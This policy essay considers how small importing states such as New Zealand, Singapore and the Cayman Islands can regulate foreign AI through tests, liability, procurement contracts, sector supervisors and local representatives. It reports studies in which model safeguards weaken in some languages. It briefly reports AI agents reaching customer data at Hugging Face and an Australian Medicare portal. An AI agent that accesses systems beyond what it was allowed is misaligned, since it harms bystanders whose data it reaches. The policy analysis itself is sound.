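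### A clinic cannot tell a good model from a slightly worse one

Allison Koenecke and colleagues, in *Careless Whisper* (2024), ran thousands of audio clips through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had spoken, and nearly four in ten of these inventions were harmful, for example by adding violence to an innocent remark. Later that year, the Associated Press reported that some 30,000 clinicians were using a note-writing product that the company Nabla had built on Whisper. The product erased the original recordings for data safety, so a doctor who doubted a note could not check it against the recording.

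Speech models have improved since then, so the 1% figure is not a reliable estimate for current products. But rare errors are hard for any single buyer to find. If a program invents text in 1% of notes, a clinic that checks 50 notes against recordings has a 60% chance of finding no invented text. It would need to check about 300 notes to be 95% sure of catching at least one case.

Comparing vendors is harder still. To tell a program that errs in 1% of notes from one that errs in 2%, doctors would have to check roughly 2,300 notes from each, and they would still miss the difference one time in five. No clinic will do that, and fifty clinics that each checked a fiftieth of the notes without sharing the results would learn almost nothing. A health ministry could do it once for all of them. Governments already accept this kind of argument for public testing of medicines and building materials.

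### Tests abroad leave out small languages

A clinic could rely on tests done elsewhere if they covered patients like its own. The most relevant official effort is a joint exercise in ten languages by government AI institutes and offices. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts, had native speakers check them, and used them to test two open-weight models. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, in Japanese and Mandarin as well as in Kiswahili, but stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English results.

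The institutes chose ten languages in which they had fluent staff. The list included Malay but not Māori, Icelandic or Dhivehi. Singapore, itself a small importer, led the work. A language seems to get tested when a government whose staff speak it does some of the testing.

Few languages have good tests of any kind. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) reports that fewer than 30 of about 7,000 languages have comprehensive benchmarks that do not depend on machine translation. Icelandic has several benchmarks, but some are faulty. One corrupts correct sentences and asks the model which are wrong. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) found that some of the corrupted Icelandic sentences were still grammatical, so the benchmark can mark down a model for knowing the language well. The benchmark's makers had not involved native speakers.

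#### How large the gaps are

For a clinic, the most useful evidence concerns medical accuracy. *HealMed* (2026) compared models' accuracy on medical questions in six languages with plentiful training text, such as English and Japanese, and in three with less (Thai, Swahili and Zulu). The five proprietary models averaged 79% to 84% in the second group, 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower than in the first. None of the open-source or specialised medical models averaged above 60% in the second group. The best of these overall, Qwen3-32B-thinking, dropped 21.7 points between the groups. Its small size by current standards may explain the drop better than its open weights do.

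*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) found a wider gap in Hausa, a language with tens of millions of speakers in West Africa. Graders judged 5% of the English answers from five locally run models harmful, but 38% of the Hausa answers. The one frontier model tested gave no harmful answers in either language. Every model answered competently in English. Sickle cell disease was the subject on which the locally run models did best in English and worst in Hausa. A hospital in northern Nigeria that relied on English scores could therefore have chosen one of these models for questions about sickle cell disease, where its Hausa answers were most dangerous.

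A clinic that tries to avoid the problem by translating everything into English and back will get very poor results in the languages that models handle worst. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) describes translations from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages, in which models often invented entire medical conversations.

Whether models are worse at refusing harmful requests in small languages is less certain. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, with 75 harmful requests in English and five other languages. It recorded no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 in the others. With only 75 prompts, however, the true English rate could be as high as 4%, and another AI model labelled the answers. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used many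 more responses and found that 22 of 61 model configurations failed most often in English. OpenAI's models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, but xAI's Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22% of the English prompts and only 12% of the Bengali ones. Answers in languages with little training text also varied more when the researchers repeated a question, so a single round of testing can easily mislead.

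Models are therefore not always less safe in small languages. The gap depends on the model, so someone has to measure it for each one. Most of these studies also concern languages with far more speakers than Icelandic or Dhivehi. Models might be safer in Icelandic than in Hausa, because so much Icelandic text is online, but they might also be less safe.

The language premise is weaker for the Cayman Islands and Singapore, which do most of their official business in English, and for much of New Zealand's official business. But English-speaking countries have their own accents, minorities and laws. In a 2020 American study, Koenecke and colleagues found that speech-recognition systems from five large companies got about 35 words in 100 wrong for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. An average over all speakers would have hidden the difference. A test written for American users is also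 unlikely to cover what New Zealand law requires of a landlord.

#### Why not let larger countries do it?

Seymour has said that New Zealand could regulate AI for itself but that "our best play is to be a fast follower" while others argue it out, according to the Otago Daily Times' *AI enters election campaign arena*. This is sensible in several respects. Published test results are free to read. If the European Union or the United States makes a developer fix a fault in a hosted model, the developer will usually fix it for New Zealand customers too, because separate versions cost money. Large countries can also afford tests of models' hacking or biological skills that small ones cannot.

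Free-riding on other countries' work is probably the right policy for properties that are the same everywhere, such as whether a model can write a working cyberattack. It fails for properties that only the small country cares about. EU regulators have no reason to check a model's Dhivehi, so the Maldives has nothing to follow. A country that follows others must also employ someone to read what they publish and decide what applies at home. And its interests can diverge from those of the country it follows, as they did when the United States suspended foreign access to some models in June 2026.

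### The developer is out of reach

In 2023 Brian Hood, the mayor of an Australian shire, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had described him as having gone to prison for bribery that he had helped to expose. He dropped the claim the following year, even though he had a lawyer and a public profile and the statement was plainly false.

A patient harmed by a faulty note would have a harder time. The patient would have to find out which model wrote the note, which even the clinic may not know, and show that the model, not the software around it, caused the error. A local court would have to accept the case against a foreign company. If the patient won and the company refused to pay, a court in the company's home country would have to enforce the judgment. Few people would do all that for a few thousand dollars. The developer's contract is with the software company or the cloud host, and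 it usually caps what the developer will pay.

Regulators can also struggle to enforce their orders against foreign companies. In 2021 Australia's privacy regulator ordered Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of face images from the web, to stop collecting images of Australians and delete the ones it had. In 2024 the regulator announced that it would not pursue the matter further, although there was no public sign that Clearview had complied.

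Patients can still complain about the clinic or claim against it, but then the clinic bears the cost, even though it could not have repaired the model. New Zealand's public accident compensation scheme pays for many injuries caused by medical treatment and, in exchange, bars most lawsuits for damages over them. A patient there may get help quickly, but taxpayers and levy payers cover the cost. The developer may never hear of the case, so there has to be another way to report it to them.

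### People who never chose the product

The harms described so far all begin with a local buyer, but agents can also harm people who bought nothing. The customers whose data OpenAI's agents reached at Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests, and an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026. These people could not have protected themselves by choosing a better vendor or reading a contract more carefully.

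Image generators also harm people who don't use them. Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, gives the example of sexualised deepfakes, which show people in sexual images without their consent and mostly target women and girls. She points out that such harms can occur in New Zealand wherever the company behind the system is based (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*).

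A small state could not have prevented either break-in by regulating its clinics. Unlike the others, this premise therefore supports measures for learning of an intrusion quickly and a criminal law that covers what people do with the tools.

### A rule for choosing measures

The five premises justify doing something, but a country with a handful of officials has to choose. One way is to compare a measure's expected benefits with its cost, counting catastrophe as one benefit among others. A measure pays if

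B + p × r × L > C

B is the everyday harm the measure prevents. C is its cost, including the value of any products the country loses because of it. The chance of a catastrophe during the period is p, L is what the country would lose in one, and r is the share of that expected loss that the measure removes. If p is 0, the middle term is 0 and the only benefit is B.

Take the clinic's country of one million people over ten years. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a tenth of the population, and value each life at $5 million, which is within the range that governments use when they decide on road safety. L is then $500 billion. The other figures are also invented:

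- The incident contact point is one official at $200,000 a year, who receives reports of AI faults and passes on warnings.
- The procurement standard applies to $200 million of public spending on AI products and prevents failures worth 6% of it. It needs two officials and raises prices by 2%.
- The licensing regime requires approval before anyone may offer a general-purpose model in the country. It needs 15 officials and costs the country another $30 million in products that arrive late or never.

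| Measure (ten-year totals, $ million) | B | C | r | Benefit at p = 0 | Benefit at p = 1% | Benefit at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident contact point | 1.8 | 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.80: does not pay | 1.85: does not pay | 2.30: pays |
| Procurement standard | 12 | 8 | 1 in 100,000 | 12.00: pays | 12.05: pays | 12.50: pays |
| Licensing regime | 10 | 60 | 1 in 50,000 | 10.00: does not pay | 10.10: does not pay | 11.00: does not pay |

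Only the decision on the contact point depends on p, and it changes at p = 4%. If the country gives the job to a desk that already handles cyber incidents, the contact point costs half as much and is worth its cost even at p = 0. A minister who thinks catastrophe is impossible and one who puts its probability at 10% can then agree on all three measures.

#### Why r is so small

Even with heavy use, the clinic's country would account for only about 0.06% of Claude's traffic. If a catastrophe was equally likely to begin with any use of AI anywhere in the world, a licensing regime that made every use inside the country perfectly safe would remove 0.06% of the risk. That is less than the 0.1% it would have to remove to be worthwhile at p = 10%.

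The true figure is surely much lower than 0.06%. A catastrophe might begin inside a developer's own laboratory, where no importing state has inspectors. Or it might begin with a malicious user, who could use a model in another country or download one. The consequences would reach the small country whatever its licences required.

This reasoning applies to preventing a catastrophe, but a small state has much more control over how badly one would hurt it. If paper records and offline backups reduced the country's losses by 1%, they would be worth $50 million at p = 1%, far more than the catastrophe term contributes anywhere in the table.

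The table also counts only the country's own losses. A government that gave equal weight to deaths abroad would multiply L by about 8,000, raising the licensing regime's catastrophe term at p = 1% from $100,000 to $800 million. Leaving those deaths out is a serious objection to the way most finance ministries would use the rule. But including them makes the answer depend almost entirely on r, which nobody can measure to one part in 50,000. r could be negative if licensing pushed people from a monitored hosted model to an altered download.

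A government that takes this wider view would probably do better to join other states than to license models alone. Andrew Lensen, who lectures in AI at Victoria University of Wellington, would like a global agreement to slow AI development but doubts that current politics allow one. In *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026), he suggests that New Zealand band together with other middle powers. Twenty countries acting together might have an r large enough to matter.

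#### Would the rules drive suppliers away?

Complying with a rule costs a supplier about the same whether the market has one million people or 300 million. A developer that earns very little in a small country may therefore release its product there last, or not at all, and a clinic there may go without a tool that would have saved its doctors an hour a day. Incident reports do not cover products that were never released, so officials tend to undercount these losses.

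The objection is a serious one against licensing, although the regime in the table would cost more than its ordinary benefit even if no supplier left, since its staff alone cost $30 million and that benefit is $10 million. The objection is weaker against rules for deployers, because a foreign developer need not do anything when a health ministry tells clinics to check their notes. Its strength against the procurement standard is somewhere in between. The standard has a net benefit of $4 million, which a further 2% rise in prices would eliminate, and prices might easily rise that much if one of two credible vendors dropped out. A small country should therefore ask vendors mainly for things that larger customers already require. Whether suppliers have left small markets because of regulation is a separate question.

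#### The objection from people who expect catastrophe

Some people who think catastrophe is likely would object that rules on ordinary harms are a distraction. If a ministry has three AI specialists and they spend the year on chatbot labels and copyright, nobody is left to follow warnings about loss of control or attend international talks. Worse, voters may see a new AI law and conclude that the government has dealt with the danger.

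Mudgway has the opposite worry and would be cautious about centring the safety debate on frontier models while people are already suffering serious harm from existing tools. Both describe real competition for the same few officials, though it is less severe for measures that serve both purposes. An official who takes reports about a faulty clinical program can also take one about an agent that has got into a hospital network, and a hospital that knows which models it runs can act on warnings about either. But a copyright scheme does almost nothing to prepare a country for a disaster, and someone who puts p at 10% has good reason to postpone it.

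### New Zealand's debate in 2026

New Zealand's politicians and academics debated much of this in 2026, and their policies did not match their views on catastrophe. Seymour recalled learning at engineering school that by around 2035 machine intelligence might reproduce itself and do things people could not control, yet he wants to follow other countries' rules. Chlöe Swarbrick, co-leader of the Green Party, wants binding regulation, although she dismisses "claims of existential destruction by tech billionaires" (quoted in the Otago Daily Times).

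The Green plan would bar fully automated decisions in public services that could substantively affect someone's life. It would also require explicit consent for the use of data in AI training and give workers a say in decisions about AI in their workplaces. The party separately proposed a one-year moratorium on data centres. The Otago Daily Times asks whether a moratorium might leave more of the country's data offshore.

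Labour would put its Office of AI inside the prime minister's department, using existing resources, and give a senior minister responsibility for AI. It might make the online safety regulator independent of the Department of Internal Affairs. It would also ban non-consensual deepfake pornography, which directly addresses one of Mudgway's examples. Reuben Davidson, the party's technology spokesperson, could not say what the policy would cost. Nobody can apply the decision rule to the policy without that figure, and using "existing resources" would take some officials off other work. Seymour agreed that "somebody in government" should be in charge of AI policy, so a coordinating office has some support on both sides.

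The academics began their campaign before the election. In *NZ’s approach to AI continues to favour slop over substance*, McGavin, Lensen and Mudgway (2026) recall that they and other experts sent the government an open letter about nine months earlier, asking for regulation and a body responsible for AI. Of the parties they contacted, only the Greens signed. Lensen now proposes an institute like Australia's, with a mandate to oversee how New Zealanders use AI. He argues for it mainly as a way to prepare for existing and emerging harms, though he also thinks it would get the country into international discussions.

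New Zealanders are uneasy about AI. In a late-2025 survey of 1,003 adults, reported in InternetNZ's *New Zealanders concerned about AI harm and impact on society*, 52% were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on society and 64% were concerned about insufficient regulation. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *2026 annual survey on privacy*, only 18% were very or extremely confident that the law adequately protects personal information. The Office also reports that 67% were concerned about organisations using AI and personal data to make decisions about people, up five points in a year. McGavin and colleagues cite a figure of 81% for the share of people who think AI regulation is necessary.

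These figures show that voters would accept regulation, but concern is a poor measure of B. People can worry about rare harms and miss common ones, such as errors in medical notes. One NZ's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring experience. In it, 70% of AI users reported at least one problem with an AI-powered service in the past year. One NZ is a telecommunications company, and a "problem" could be anything from a false accusation to a chatbot that would not put a customer through to a person.

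The election on 7 November left the decision to parties that disagree. Christopher Luxon of the National Party leads a caretaker government and is negotiating with ACT, New Zealand First and Opportunity, a centrist party that won its first seven seats. The Straits Times' *New Zealand acting PM Luxon to be acting finance minister* reports that Labour won the Hamilton East electorate by 189 votes after a recount, with the result announced on 5 December. If National had won the seat, the old coalition could have governed without Opportunity. Opportunity's leader, Qiulae Wong, campaigned for the government to take the lead on AI standards.

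As of 6 December the four parties had not agreed on a government, so their campaign positions are the best guide to what they might do about AI. ACT would follow other countries, while Opportunity would set standards at home. An online safety regulator may be the proposal most likely to go ahead, because National had already included one in its plan to ban under-16s from social media.

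## Governing through local users: existing law, sector regulators and public purchasing

In October and November 2026, without waiting for the coalition talks, three New Zealand regulators told banks and businesses what existing law requires of anyone who uses AI. They needed no new statute and did not have to approach a developer in California or Beijing, because they were addressing deployers.

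The deployer is the easiest party for a small state to control. A clinic, for example, has an address, a bank account and a licence it could lose, and a local court can order it to compensate a patient. Many deployers also have a regulator that already knows their business, such as a health inspectorate or a central bank.

The deployer also chooses the use, which often affects safety more than the choice of model. The same model can tidy up a clinic's letters or help decide which callers need an ambulance. Unlike a developer with millions of customers, the clinic can tell whether a mistake would mean a misspelled name or a missed heart attack.

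### Consumer and competition law

On 18 November, New Zealand's Commerce Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, published guidance on how two Acts from 1986 apply to businesses' use of AI. These are the Fair Trading Act and the Commerce Act, which bans price fixing and other anti-competitive conduct. The guidance created no new duties. The Commission's deputy chair, Anne Callinan, said that businesses remain accountable for outcomes whether people, algorithms or AI systems make the decisions, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand regulator issues AI guidance for businesses* (2026).

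News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026) reports that this responsibility extends to tools bought from an outside provider. A shop with an imported chatbot is therefore in much the same position as Air Canada was. The Commission advises businesses to take steps that a shop with four staff can manage without understanding how the model works: knowing where they use AI, reviewing AI-written content before publishing it, testing chatbots regularly and keeping records that support their claims.

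Pricing software is a less obvious case. Suppose most of the motels in a town set their rates with the same imported program, which learns from every motel's bookings. The program could keep prices high without the owners ever speaking to each other. The Commission regards an algorithm as another way of running a cartel, and it warns that using an independent technology provider does not automatically protect a business. The maximum penalty for a company is NZ$10 million, three times its gain or 10% of its turnover, whichever is greatest. The Commission suggests asking the vendor whether competitors' information affects the program's recommendations, but a motel owner will rarely be able to check the answer.

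Penalties for misleading customers are lower, with a maximum of NZ$600,000 for each breach (Strydom, 2026, *What the Commerce Commission’s Guidance Means for Employers*). That would ruin many clinics, but a large bank could easily pay it. Britain's competition regulator took the same position on AI agents in March 2026, and it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover (Black, 2026, *CMA Focus On Agentic AI And Impact On Consumers*).

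The main weakness of both New Zealand Acts is timing. The Commerce Commission's *Q and As AI webinar* explains that they deal with conduct after it has occurred. Someone has to notice the harm first, and a customer who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never find out that it was wrong.

The clinic also has to be careful about its contract with the vendor. New Zealand's *Fair Trading Act 1986* generally prevents a business from contracting out of its duties to consumers. But two businesses may agree in writing that the ban on misleading conduct won't apply between them, provided this is fair and reasonable. A clinic could therefore give up its claim against a vendor that exaggerated what the program could do and still be fully liable to its patients.

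### Sector supervision

Supervisors can question firms before anyone is hurt. On 15 October 2026, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand (RBNZ) and the Financial Markets Authority (FMA) set out what they expect of firms now that frontier models exist. RBNZ supervises banks and insurers, and FMA supervises how financial firms treat their customers. RBNZ and FMA (2026) name three risks: more dangerous cyberattacks, weak governance and oversight, and growing reliance on a few outside suppliers. Their expectations build on firms' existing obligations. They expect boards to know where their firm uses AI, what the risks are and who is accountable for them.

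In May 2025 the Reserve Bank of New Zealand was only monitoring AI's effects on financial stability. News Wire's *Reserve Bank warns AI is speeding up cyber-attacks on NZ banks* (2026) reports that by November 2026 it was warning that frontier AI speeds up attacks and gives banks less time to fix flaws. This kind of supervision has an advantage over rules on buying AI because it also prepares banks for attacks that use models they never bought.

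A supervisor can also see when too many firms depend on the same supplier, which no single firm can see from its own records. If a bank's fraud-detection model stops working, its customers can move their money to another bank, unless every bank in the country uses the same model. Australia's financial supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, calls part of this danger "sovereign access risk" and warns that a service relying on one offshore frontier model could fail because of a regulatory decision made overseas.

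#### Singapore's more detailed rules

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has gone further than New Zealand, whose expectations concentrate on cyber risk. The MAS guidelines of 7 October 2026 apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) describes the main requirements. Each institution should keep an inventory of its AI systems that records their approved uses and the people accountable for them. It should assess each use by how much harm poor performance could do and how much the system may do on its own. Basic rules, such as a ban on entering client information, are enough for proofreading emails, while credit decisions and insurance underwriting need much stricter controls. An institution does not have to set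 up a special AI committee if its existing ones can do the job.

The most useful part of the guidelines for an importer covers suppliers that cannot or will not answer questions. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026), an institution should seek adequate assurance from the supplier, judge whether the product suits the intended use, and add its own controls where the assurance falls short. For example, a bank that cannot learn how a model was tested might have staff check every output or use the model only for minor decisions. If the risk is still too high, the bank should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the product. This approach is realistic for a small market because the bank can comply even when the supplier refuses to cooperate.

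MAS opened its consultation in November 2025, but the expectations on outside suppliers do not apply until October 2028. Even then they will be guidelines rather than law, though MAS takes guidelines into account when it judges a firm. Banks will probably have replaced their models several times by 2028, but the guidelines should still be usable because they do not refer to any particular model.

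MAS also had help from industry that few small states could find at home. The Business Times' *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (2026) reports that 24 banks, insurers and other firms worked with it on a set of handbooks, one of them 173 pages long. Supervisors elsewhere can borrow from these handbooks and from the 12 practices for managing AI that the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, published in October 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes the practices as a toolkit that firms can fit into their existing controls.

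#### Equipping existing bodies in the Cayman Islands

The Cayman Islands, with 89,000 people and a large financial industry, have no dedicated AI regulator and do not plan to create one. Tamsin Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the AI work of the territory's digital strategy taskforce, says a separate regulator would be illogical at that scale. *When the framework doesn't fit* (Deasey-Weinstein, 2026) proposes training and equipping the financial regulator, which already works with risk-based rules, and the Office of the Ombudsman, which handles cross-border compliance. Officials would also learn from a network of contacts in Singapore, Malta, the Isle of Man and Britain.

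The proposal has much in its favour. A new agency would compete for the same few specialists and spend its first year hiring and finding an office. Deasey-Weinstein also points out that the territory can bring every relevant decision-maker together and test an approach within months. By contrast, the European Union set aside roughly €1 billion for its AI Act and still fell behind. Only 8 of its 27 members had designated a single point of contact.

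The EU's delays show that a large new system is hard to build, but not that existing bodies can do the work. The Cayman approach is still a plan, with no results to judge. It also works best where a capable regulator already exists. The financial regulator can question a bank about its lending model, but someone still has to decide which body should question a private school that buys an AI tutor.

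### What a purchasing contract can require

A government is usually one of the largest deployers of AI in its own country, and it can put conditions in a contract without passing a law. Few buyers seem to have done so for AI. In late 2025 APRA, Australia's prudential regulator, reviewed how large financial institutions were using AI. Their contracts often had no audit rights, no notice of model updates and no duty to report incidents, according to IDM's *APRA Threatens Action Over AI Governance Failures* (2026). Some institutions may have asked for these terms and been refused. Others probably never asked, since APRA also found boards relying too heavily on vendors' presentations.

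A useful contract has seven main clauses.

The contract should require the vendor to name the developer, the model, the dated version or file hash, any fine-tuning, and every other company that handles the data. Shareef proposes that vendors supply this as a machine-readable bill of materials. The contract should also let the ministry cancel and recover its money if the list is false.

*Notice of changes.* The vendor gives the ministry, say, 30 days' notice before changing the model, its instructions or its filters, and lets the ministry keep the old version while ministry staff repeat their tests. Urgent security fixes need an exception, with same-day notice. The ministry should also ask what notice the vendor's own suppliers have promised. If a change could alter who qualifies for a public service, Shareef would also require fairness testing.

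*Test results.* The vendor provides test results for the version it is selling, in the languages the public will use. The ministry also needs permission to run its own tests and share the results, because some software licences have long forbidden customers to publish performance tests, which might prevent one hospital from warning another.

*Data location.* The contract lists the countries where the vendor may store and process data, and it forbids training on that data without consent. Requiring all data to stay in the country would rule out most hosted frontier models, so a list of acceptable countries is often more practical. Location alone doesn't determine whose law applies, because American authorities can in some circumstances require an American company to hand over data it stores abroad.

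*Incident notice.* The vendor reports serious faults and security breaches within a fixed time, such as 72 hours, including those that first appeared at another customer. If incidents at other customers were left out, the ministry might hear only about failures in its own system, which it is most likely to notice itself.

A ministry with three specialists will not send inspectors to a data centre abroad. It can accept an independent auditor's report on the vendor's security, but such a report provides little evidence of whether the program gives good medical advice. The right to keep full logs is more useful, because local doctors can then look up what the program recommended and which version was running.

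*Exit.* The vendor returns the data in a usable form, helps with the move to another product, and charges no penalty if the ministry leaves because the model has changed for the worse. Shareef also proposes that vendors place a copy of the model in escrow, where a third party holds it and releases it under agreed conditions. A vendor that fine-tunes an open-weight model could agree to this, but a frontier developer is very unlikely to hand over its weights for a small contract.

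### Buying a triage assistant

Suppose a health ministry in a country of one million people runs a telephone advice line. Nurses answer 100,000 calls a year and decide how urgently each caller needs care. About 2,000 of the calls are emergencies, and the nurses miss 100 of them. A vendor offers an AI program that listens to each call and estimates its urgency. All these figures are invented.

The ministry first asks, as MAS does of a bank's AI, how much harm a mistake could do and how much the program may do alone. A program that spoke directly to callers could give fatal advice that nobody had checked, so the ministry rules that out. It requires the nurse to record a judgement before seeing the program's estimate, so that the estimate cannot influence that judgement. The program may then raise the urgency of a call but never lower it.

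Under this design, if the program overlooks an emergency, the caller gets the same care as before, so the risk is now false alarms. If the program catches 60 of the 100 missed emergencies but also flags 3% of the 98,000 other calls, it will send 2,940 extra people to emergency departments each year. That is 49 false alarms for each emergency caught and about eight extra patients a day, which the hospitals say they can manage.

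The ministry puts these numbers in the tender, along with the seven clauses, and makes payment depend on an acceptance test. The test uses 200 recorded calls from the past two years in which a nurse missed an emergency, and a large sample of ordinary calls. In each language separately, the program must flag at least half of the missed emergencies and no more than 3% of the ordinary calls.

The program flags 130 of the 200 missed emergencies, or 65%, which seems comfortably enough to pass. But it flags only 12 of the 40 calls in the country's second language. The ministry accepts the program for the main language only, pays a lower price, and gives the vendor a year to close the gap. Callers who speak the second language keep the service they had, which is unfair to them.

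Eight months later, the vendor tells the ministry that its supplier is replacing the underlying model. The ministry repeats the test. The new version catches slightly more emergencies, but its false alarm rate has doubled to 6%, or about 16 extra patients a day, whom the hospitals cannot take. The ministry keeps the old version until the supplier retires it, then switches the program off.

Withdrawal is fairly easy because the ministry planned for it. The contract names the official who can order it and releases the ministry from further payments. The nurses have been making their own judgements, so the line stays open that night. Staff save the logs, tell the health regulator why they stopped and send the test results to other hospitals using the same product. The decision to withdraw should also account for the 60 or so emergencies a year that the program might have caught.

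### Limits of control through deployers

The ministry in the example did almost everything right but could not repair the model. It could only limit its use of the model, wait for a fix or stop using it. Getting the fault corrected in the model itself requires duties on developers.

Small buyers also have trouble getting the seven clauses, because a global supplier will usually offer them only its standard terms. A local vendor that depends on the ministry's business may agree to much more.

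#### Buying together

One response is to buy jointly. Shareef suggests bargaining through regional bodies such as the Caribbean Community and the Pacific Islands Forum. A good precedent is the joint purchasing service for medicines that a group of small eastern Caribbean states, with well under a million people between them, set up in 1986. Members agreed to buy the medicines on a common list only through the service, and they kept money on deposit at their shared central bank so that suppliers would be paid promptly. A survey of 20 common drugs in 2001–02 found that the joint prices averaged 44% less than those individual countries paid.

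AI products are harder to buy jointly. A medicine works the same in Dominica and Grenada, but a triage program has to fit each country's language, hospitals and records system. The Caribbean states also gained mainly from lower prices, whereas an AI buyer may care more about logs and notice of changes. Even together, these states would be a tiny customer for a frontier developer.

Countries that buy jointly could still negotiate one set of clauses with the smaller companies that sell finished programs, then each run their own acceptance test. That would save legal work even if it didn't lower the price. A country can start with one ministry contract that all its public clinics may use.

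#### Tools and people outside the contract

Many employees use AI that their employer never bought. A nurse might paste a patient's symptoms into a free chatbot on a personal phone. APRA found that financial institutions mostly relied on written policies, or on detecting such use afterwards, instead of technical restrictions to prevent it. A hospital can block chatbots on its own computers but not on its nurses' phones, so it will probably do better if it also provides an approved tool that nurses prefer.

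Contracts do even less for people who are not customers, patients or staff of any local deployer. When a parent asks a foreign chatbot about a child's fever, no local buyer has tested the system, no nurse checks the answer and there is no ministry to complain to. Someone whose face appears in a deepfake made by a stranger also lacks these protections. In both cases there is no local deployer to regulate, so the state has to deal with the foreign supplier or the person who misused its product.

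## Setting conditions for foreign suppliers

The company behind a foreign chatbot may have no office, staff or bank account in the country where people use it. Some governments therefore require foreign suppliers to appoint a local representative to answer for them. If that fails, a government can cut off a supplier's access to its market.

### A representative inside the country

South Korea, with about 52 million people, is not a small economy, but its AI Basic Act has a rule that small ones could copy. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. 정 and 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, explain that Article 4 covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. Article 36 requires some foreign AI companies without a Korean address or office to appoint a domestic representative. Under Article 29 of the enforcement decree, a company must do so if it meets any one of these criteria,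 shown with dollar figures from the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year
- a past fine for ignoring an order from the science ministry to stop or correct something

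The representative files the results of safety measures for the most advanced models, asks the ministry whether a system counts as "high-impact", and helps the company carry out the safeguards for such systems. The company is liable if the representative breaks the law in doing this work. The company must also publish the representative's name and contact details, so a parent could write to the representative, although handling complaints is not among the listed tasks.

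Compliance has been slow. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) named OpenAI and Google as companies that met the criteria when the Act took effect. But 이's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (2026) reports that only Anthropic had finished registering a domestic representative by 7 August. Google was still correcting its application, and OpenAI had not completed its own. People in the industry told 이 that the companies had been talking to the ministry since before the Act began and did not think the formality was urgent. Some may also be waiting for the outcome of a bill that would require companies with a Korean subsidiary to appoint that subsidiary first.

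The penalty gives foreign suppliers little reason to appoint a representative quickly. It is a flat 20 million won (about $13,000), however often a company offends, and the ministry is generally not fining anyone for at least the first year. Korea's privacy law has a separate representative duty with a firmer deadline of 2 April 2026. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reports that OpenAI updated its Korean privacy policy one day before that deadline. A third duty, under consumer law, takes effect on 21 January 2027, and companies that miss the date may face immediate investigations, according to *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee, 2026). A small country would do better to write one representative duty for all its digital laws, so that a supplier has only one form to file.

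A small importing economy should also choose its own thresholds. Korea's already exempt all but the largest foreign companies, which IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticizes. In a country of one million people, a product would reach a threshold of one million daily users only if everyone used it every day. Korea's total revenue test would still cover frontier developers, but it would miss a small foreign company that sold a note-writing program to half the country's clinics.

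The choice of representative also matters, because a law firm can receive a regulator's letters but cannot explain why a chatbot gave a dangerous answer. Before the privacy rule changed, Korea's privacy regulator found that 16 foreign companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, used a law firm or other outside company as their representative even though they had Korean subsidiaries.

### Duties on importers

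The European Union also puts duties on local companies that bring in foreign AI. Its AI Act classes some uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and triage of emergency patients, so the health ministry's triage assistant would probably qualify. Article 22 requires a foreign provider of a high-risk system to appoint an authorised representative in the EU. Under Article 23, an importer must check that the provider has assessed the system, written the technical documentation and appointed the representative. An importer that has good reason to think the system breaks the rules must not sell it. Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties.

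These rules suit a small state because the importer has a local address. But they depend on somebody having assessed the product, and a country without its own assessors would have to accept foreign paperwork. They also don't cover some purchases. If a clinic subscribes on a foreign company's website, there may be no importer.

Articles 22 and 23 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's "AI Omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The law firm King & Spalding sees the need for a delay as evidence of a structural deficiency, because the standards and other mechanisms for compliance were not ready.

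The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Article 54 requires most foreign developers of these models to appoint a representative, but exempts open-source models that do not pose systemic risk. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, and developers have until August 2027 to make older ones comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents under Article 91 and commission independent evaluations under Article 92, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. It can also restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the OECD. For Anthropic, 3% of 2025 sales would be about $138 million, roughly 10,000 times the Korean fine.

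### Blocking Grok

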